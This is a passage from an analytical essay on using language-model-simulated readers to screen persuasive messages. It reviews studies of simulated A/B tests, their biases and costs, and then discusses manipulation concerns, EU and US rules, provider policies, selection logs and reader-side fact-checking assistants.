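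This gives a fairer comparison of costs. In the earlier example campaign, σ is 2 percentage points (pp) and ρ is 0.4, which implies errors of about 4.6 pp. If those errors are all bias and individual reactions have a standard deviation of 20 pp, n is 19 people per draft. The largest possible simulated panel would then rank thirty drafts about as well as a survey of 570 real people. At the $2.50 per participant that Hewitt and colleagues assumed, that survey would cost about $1,400. Simulation is still far cheaper, but it replaces a small survey rather than a test on millions of readers.

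Extra simulated answers can compensate for bias only up to a point when the aim is to detect an effect. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a formula for the number needed:

simulated answers = human answers × variance ratio / (1 − bias/effect)²

The variance ratio compares the variance of simulated answers with that of human answers. In one of the paper's examples, a study that needs 175 people per group would need 270 simulated answers if the bias were a tenth of the effect, and about 22,000 if it were nine tenths. When the bias is as large as the effect, no number of simulated answers is enough.

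### Rerunning old A/B tests in simulation

In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Amazon researchers Hut and Masoero (2026) used simulated customers to rerun 67 past A/B comparisons of marketing designs. For each comparison, a language model played 1,000 customers based on real participants in the original test, and each simulated customer saw both versions. The simulation picked the same winner as the live test 70% of the time.

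Hut and Masoero conclude that the simulation's 70% accuracy in predicting the winners of live tests is not clear evidence that it could tell good designs from bad ones. The simulated customers tended to favour the new version, and always predicting that it would win would have been right 57% of the time. The real differences were also so small that repeating a live test would have produced the same winner only about 69% of the time.

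The simulated customers also reacted too strongly. Hut and Masoero corrected for this by comparing simulated and real behaviour from before each test. On 16 tests, the correction reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77. Much of that improvement could come from shrinking large predictions towards zero, which helps whenever the real effects are tiny. Shrinking predictions makes them more realistic but doesn't necessarily improve the choice between two versions.

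*Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) reports better results. Its simulated shoppers picked the better version in 75% of twenty tests measured by clicks and 80% of twenty measured by subscriptions. However, the researchers excluded more than half of the original tests because the live results were unclear, which made the task easier. They also tried four ways of asking the question and reported the best. Accuracy on the click tests ranged from 40% to 75% across the four, so the optimizer's curse probably inflates the top figure.

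How the shoppers are asked seems to matter a great deal. Those who saw one version at a time did no better than guessing, while those who saw both versions and rated each from 1 to 10 did best. This supports Liu and colleagues' decision to compare drafts in pairs.

*SimGym* (2026) describes simulated shoppers that browse online shops in a real web browser, and claims they can reliably predict A/B test results. To judge this claim, a buyer would need to see how often simple rules, such as always predicting a win for the new version, are right about the same tests.

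### Screening in simulation, then testing live

Hut and Masoero suggest using simulation to vet dozens of ideas and reserving live traffic for the most promising few. The table shows how much the example campaign could gain from this when each draft in the live test goes to 400 real readers.

| Method | Real readers | Expected gain over an average draft |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation picks one of thirty | 0 | 1.6 pp |
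| Live test of three random drafts | 1,200 | 1.5 pp |
| Simulation picks three, live test picks one | 1,200 | 2.7 pp |
| Live test of all thirty | 12,000 | 3.7 pp |

Screening drafts on simulated users adds 1.2 percentage points to the gain from a small live test and costs a few dollars of computing. The live test also protects against a mistake that the top drafts share. For example, Liu and colleagues' simulated audiences favoured the offer to promote an artisan on social media, so several leading drafts could have contained it. A campaign should therefore include an ordinary message in the live test, in case all three finalists are worse.

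A campaign should not use the simulated effect to decide how large its live test needs to be. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) warns that simulated pilot studies overestimate effects, so the follow-up studies on people are too small. If the real improvement is half the predicted one, the campaign will recruit a quarter of the readers it needs, and its chance of detecting the improvement will fall from 80% to about 29%.

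Screening can also discard the best message for people the model simulates badly. Hut and Masoero mention infrequent users and underrepresented groups as examples. Adding a few randomly chosen drafts to the live test would give such messages a chance of being tested and, over many campaigns, show how accurate the screening is.

### When there is only one reader

Some senders cannot confirm their choice of message with an A/B test. An applicant writes once to the director of a foundation, and the chatbot's fourth reply to the hospice donor makes sense only in that conversation. By the time the sender learns how the reader reacted, it is too late to choose a different message.

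Other senders could run a live test but don't want to risk it. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a business-services company that wanted to revise its client contracts without trying untested wording on real clients. Simulated clients with detailed profiles accepted changes to both the payment and liability terms more often than changes to liability alone, by 17 points. Without the profiles, changes to liability alone led by 15.5 points. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the missing profiles may not explain the whole reversal. A company with no human results couldn't have known which ranking to believe. Zhu and colleagues treat such results as hypotheses to test on people.

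Predictions about a single person are especially doubtful. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) compared language models with simple statistical methods fitted to human survey data, and no model beat the best of those methods at predicting individuals' answers. The models also greatly overestimated how well demographic identity predicts people's answers, so a simulated 70-year-old churchgoer may react like a stereotype. Larger models did not solve either problem.

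A sender with thousands of private conversations can't confirm any single choice of message, but it can test the scorer. It can use the scorer in a random half of the conversations, as in the reward-model experiments in Britain, and compare the results with those from the other half. Someone writing one letter to a foundation can't do this and has to trust a scorer that somebody else tested on other readers.

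### A new kind of power or a cheaper old one

Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that manipulation is ancient but argues that machine learning makes it more dangerous. A program can find one person's weaknesses and adapt its appeal as she responds, and it can do this continuously for millions of people at once. People have some protection against ordinary sales tricks, such as prices ending in 99, because many of them see the same trick and can warn each other. They lose that protection when an appeal is made for one person, because nobody else sees it. Simulation strengthens this argument, since a sender could look for a person's weaknesses without contacting her.

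The opposing view is that a search on simulated users is a focus group anyone can afford. Advertisers have always tried out messages before running them, and Simulmatics was selling a simulated electorate in 1960. Platforms already test messages on millions of real people, which gives them better evidence than any simulation.

If these systems persuaded people by finding individual weaknesses, personal information should make a large difference. In the British experiments it added only 0.43 percentage points, and the Zurich researchers found no clear benefit. Together with Chen and Zhu's results, this is fairly strong evidence that current systems cannot find the one argument that will move a particular person. The evidence is weaker for systems with richer data, because those experiments used facts such as age and party, while Cohen is concerned about long records of behaviour. Benomar and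 colleagues found that shoppers simulated from long histories predicted the results of 75% of the click tests, compared with 60% for a more representative group with shorter histories, a difference of only three tests in twenty.

How much of an advantage platforms get from their own data depends on the type of data. Profiles built from public shopping records did about as well as those built from a shopping platform's own data, getting one fewer of the twenty click tests right and two more of the twenty subscription tests. Records of how people reacted to earlier messages are more valuable, as results from the small model trained on tweets and their likes showed. Platforms hold most such records and can confirm their choices on real users, so simulation reduces a small sender's disadvantage but doesn't eliminate it.

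For senders who could have run a live test, simulation can therefore be described as a cheaper version of an old practice. It is more plausibly a new power where no live test was possible, as in private conversations and messages to one person. But errors are also hardest to discover in these cases, so senders may have much less influence than they think.

### What a live test leaves behind

Sunstein's *Manipulation* begins with an experiment that Facebook ran in 2012. For a week, the company changed the news feeds of 689,003 users, showing some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer themselves, and the same was true of positive posts. The results caused widespread alarm when they appeared in 2014, because they implied that a platform could deliberately make its users sadder or angrier.

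The effects were tiny, at most about 0.02 standard deviations, and much of the anger was therefore about the principle. Facebook had not asked these users whether they wanted to take part. The journal that published the study added an expression of concern about consent, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow US rules on human-subjects research.

If Facebook had tested its feeds on simulated users, it would not have experimented on real people, and it could then have given everyone the feed that scored best, with no comparison group. Simulation spares people the losing versions, which is an ethical advantage. But a live test can reveal harm before a full launch, because some readers complain, unsubscribe or stop visiting. A simulation reveals only the harms that the model predicts and the sender thinks to measure.

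Live tests seldom receive this kind of scrutiny, and the public hears of very few. Outsiders learned about the Facebook and Zurich experiments because the researchers disclosed them. Still, readers in a live test receive different versions and can compare them, and the company usually keeps records of who saw what. After a simulated search, the losing drafts exist only on the sender's computers, and the sender can delete them.

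### Which rules cover the search

Research ethics rules mostly protect real people. The main US regulation, the Common Rule, defines a human subject as a living individual whom researchers study through interaction, intervention or identifiable private information. A search on invented donors falls outside this definition, but a search that uses a real donor's private records may fall within it. Sending a real donor the winning message as part of a study also falls within it. The rule mainly covers federally funded research, so it usually doesn't apply to a company's marketing department.

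Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers selling a system as well as using it, so a regulator could in principle act before anyone received a message if the search tool was built to deceive. But the regulator would have to show a likely effect on people's decisions and significant harm, so the case would still depend heavily on the messages. Most fundraising appeals, even unfair ones, would not meet those requirements.

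Cohen criticised the draft of these bans for treating only certain groups as vulnerable. The final version added people in a difficult social or economic situation to those it protects because of age or disability, but it still defines vulnerability by group. A search might find that one donor gives whenever a message mentions her late brother. If she belongs to no protected group, only the more general ban on manipulation could protect her.

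The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing deceptive interfaces and requires them to label adverts and explain the main criteria for targeting. The largest platforms must also assess the risks that their systems pose to society and keep a public archive of adverts. A platform that ran its own searches on simulated users would probably have to include them in that assessment. An outside advertiser would not have to assess its searches, and the archive would contain the winning advert but not the rejected drafts or their scores. Email and private messaging fall outside the rules for platforms.

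Data protection law covers the search more directly. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, building a simulated copy of a real donor from her giving history counts as using her personal data, even if the charity never writes to her. If she objects to being profiled for direct marketing, the charity has to stop. A search that uses only a typical, invented donor avoids this rule.

Unlike regulators, AI providers can see the drafts and verdicts, which pass through their servers. OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit fraud and covert influence operations, even when nobody sends the output. More than a thousand comparisons of nearly identical messages might also attract a provider's attention. But the rules depend on the sender's purpose, which can be hidden, and comparing drafts is an ordinary use of these services. A sender can also avoid the provider's checks altogether by running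 an open model on its own computers.

### Logs, notices and assistants for readers

A selection log would contain the rejected drafts, the scores and the instructions given to the scorer. Zhu and colleagues' software already stores the simulated person, the exact input and the response for every trial, so logging is practical. A log of the 1,305 comparisons in the cost example would take up less than 10 megabytes.

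With such logs, an auditor could check whether selection favours false claims. If 10% of rejected drafts and 20% of winners contained a false claim, about 200 logged searches would be enough to detect the difference. But fraudsters would not keep accurate logs. A company that trained its writer in advance would have no search to log for each message, so an auditor would need its training records. There is no evidence yet that keeping logs changes what senders do.

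Another proposal is to tell readers what the system is designed to achieve, for example that it picks the reply most likely to bring in a donation. This follows from Cohen's account of manipulation, in which hidden intention matters more than hidden content. On this account, an app that openly uses peer pressure to help someone stop smoking is not manipulative, because the user knows and shares its aim. A notice would add little for the charity's donors, who know that the chatbot is meant to raise money. It would matter more if an apparently neutral assistant chose its answers to sell a product. It is hard to find experiments that test whether telling readers a reply was selected from many changes their response.

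Readers could also have their own assistant that checks messages for false claims and pressure. The fact-checking part already works reasonably well. In the British experiments, a language model with web search rated the accuracy of claims much as professional fact-checkers did. Those experiments did not test whether such an assistant would protect readers from a selected message.

A sender could respond by adding a copy of the assistant to its search and discarding every draft the assistant flags. If the assistant flagged half of sixteen drafts for faults unrelated to their persuasiveness, the sender would choose from eight, and its gain would fall by only about 20%. If the flags were accurate, the reader would benefit, because the winning draft would be free of those faults. But if the assistant missed some kinds of deception, the search would favour drafts that used them.
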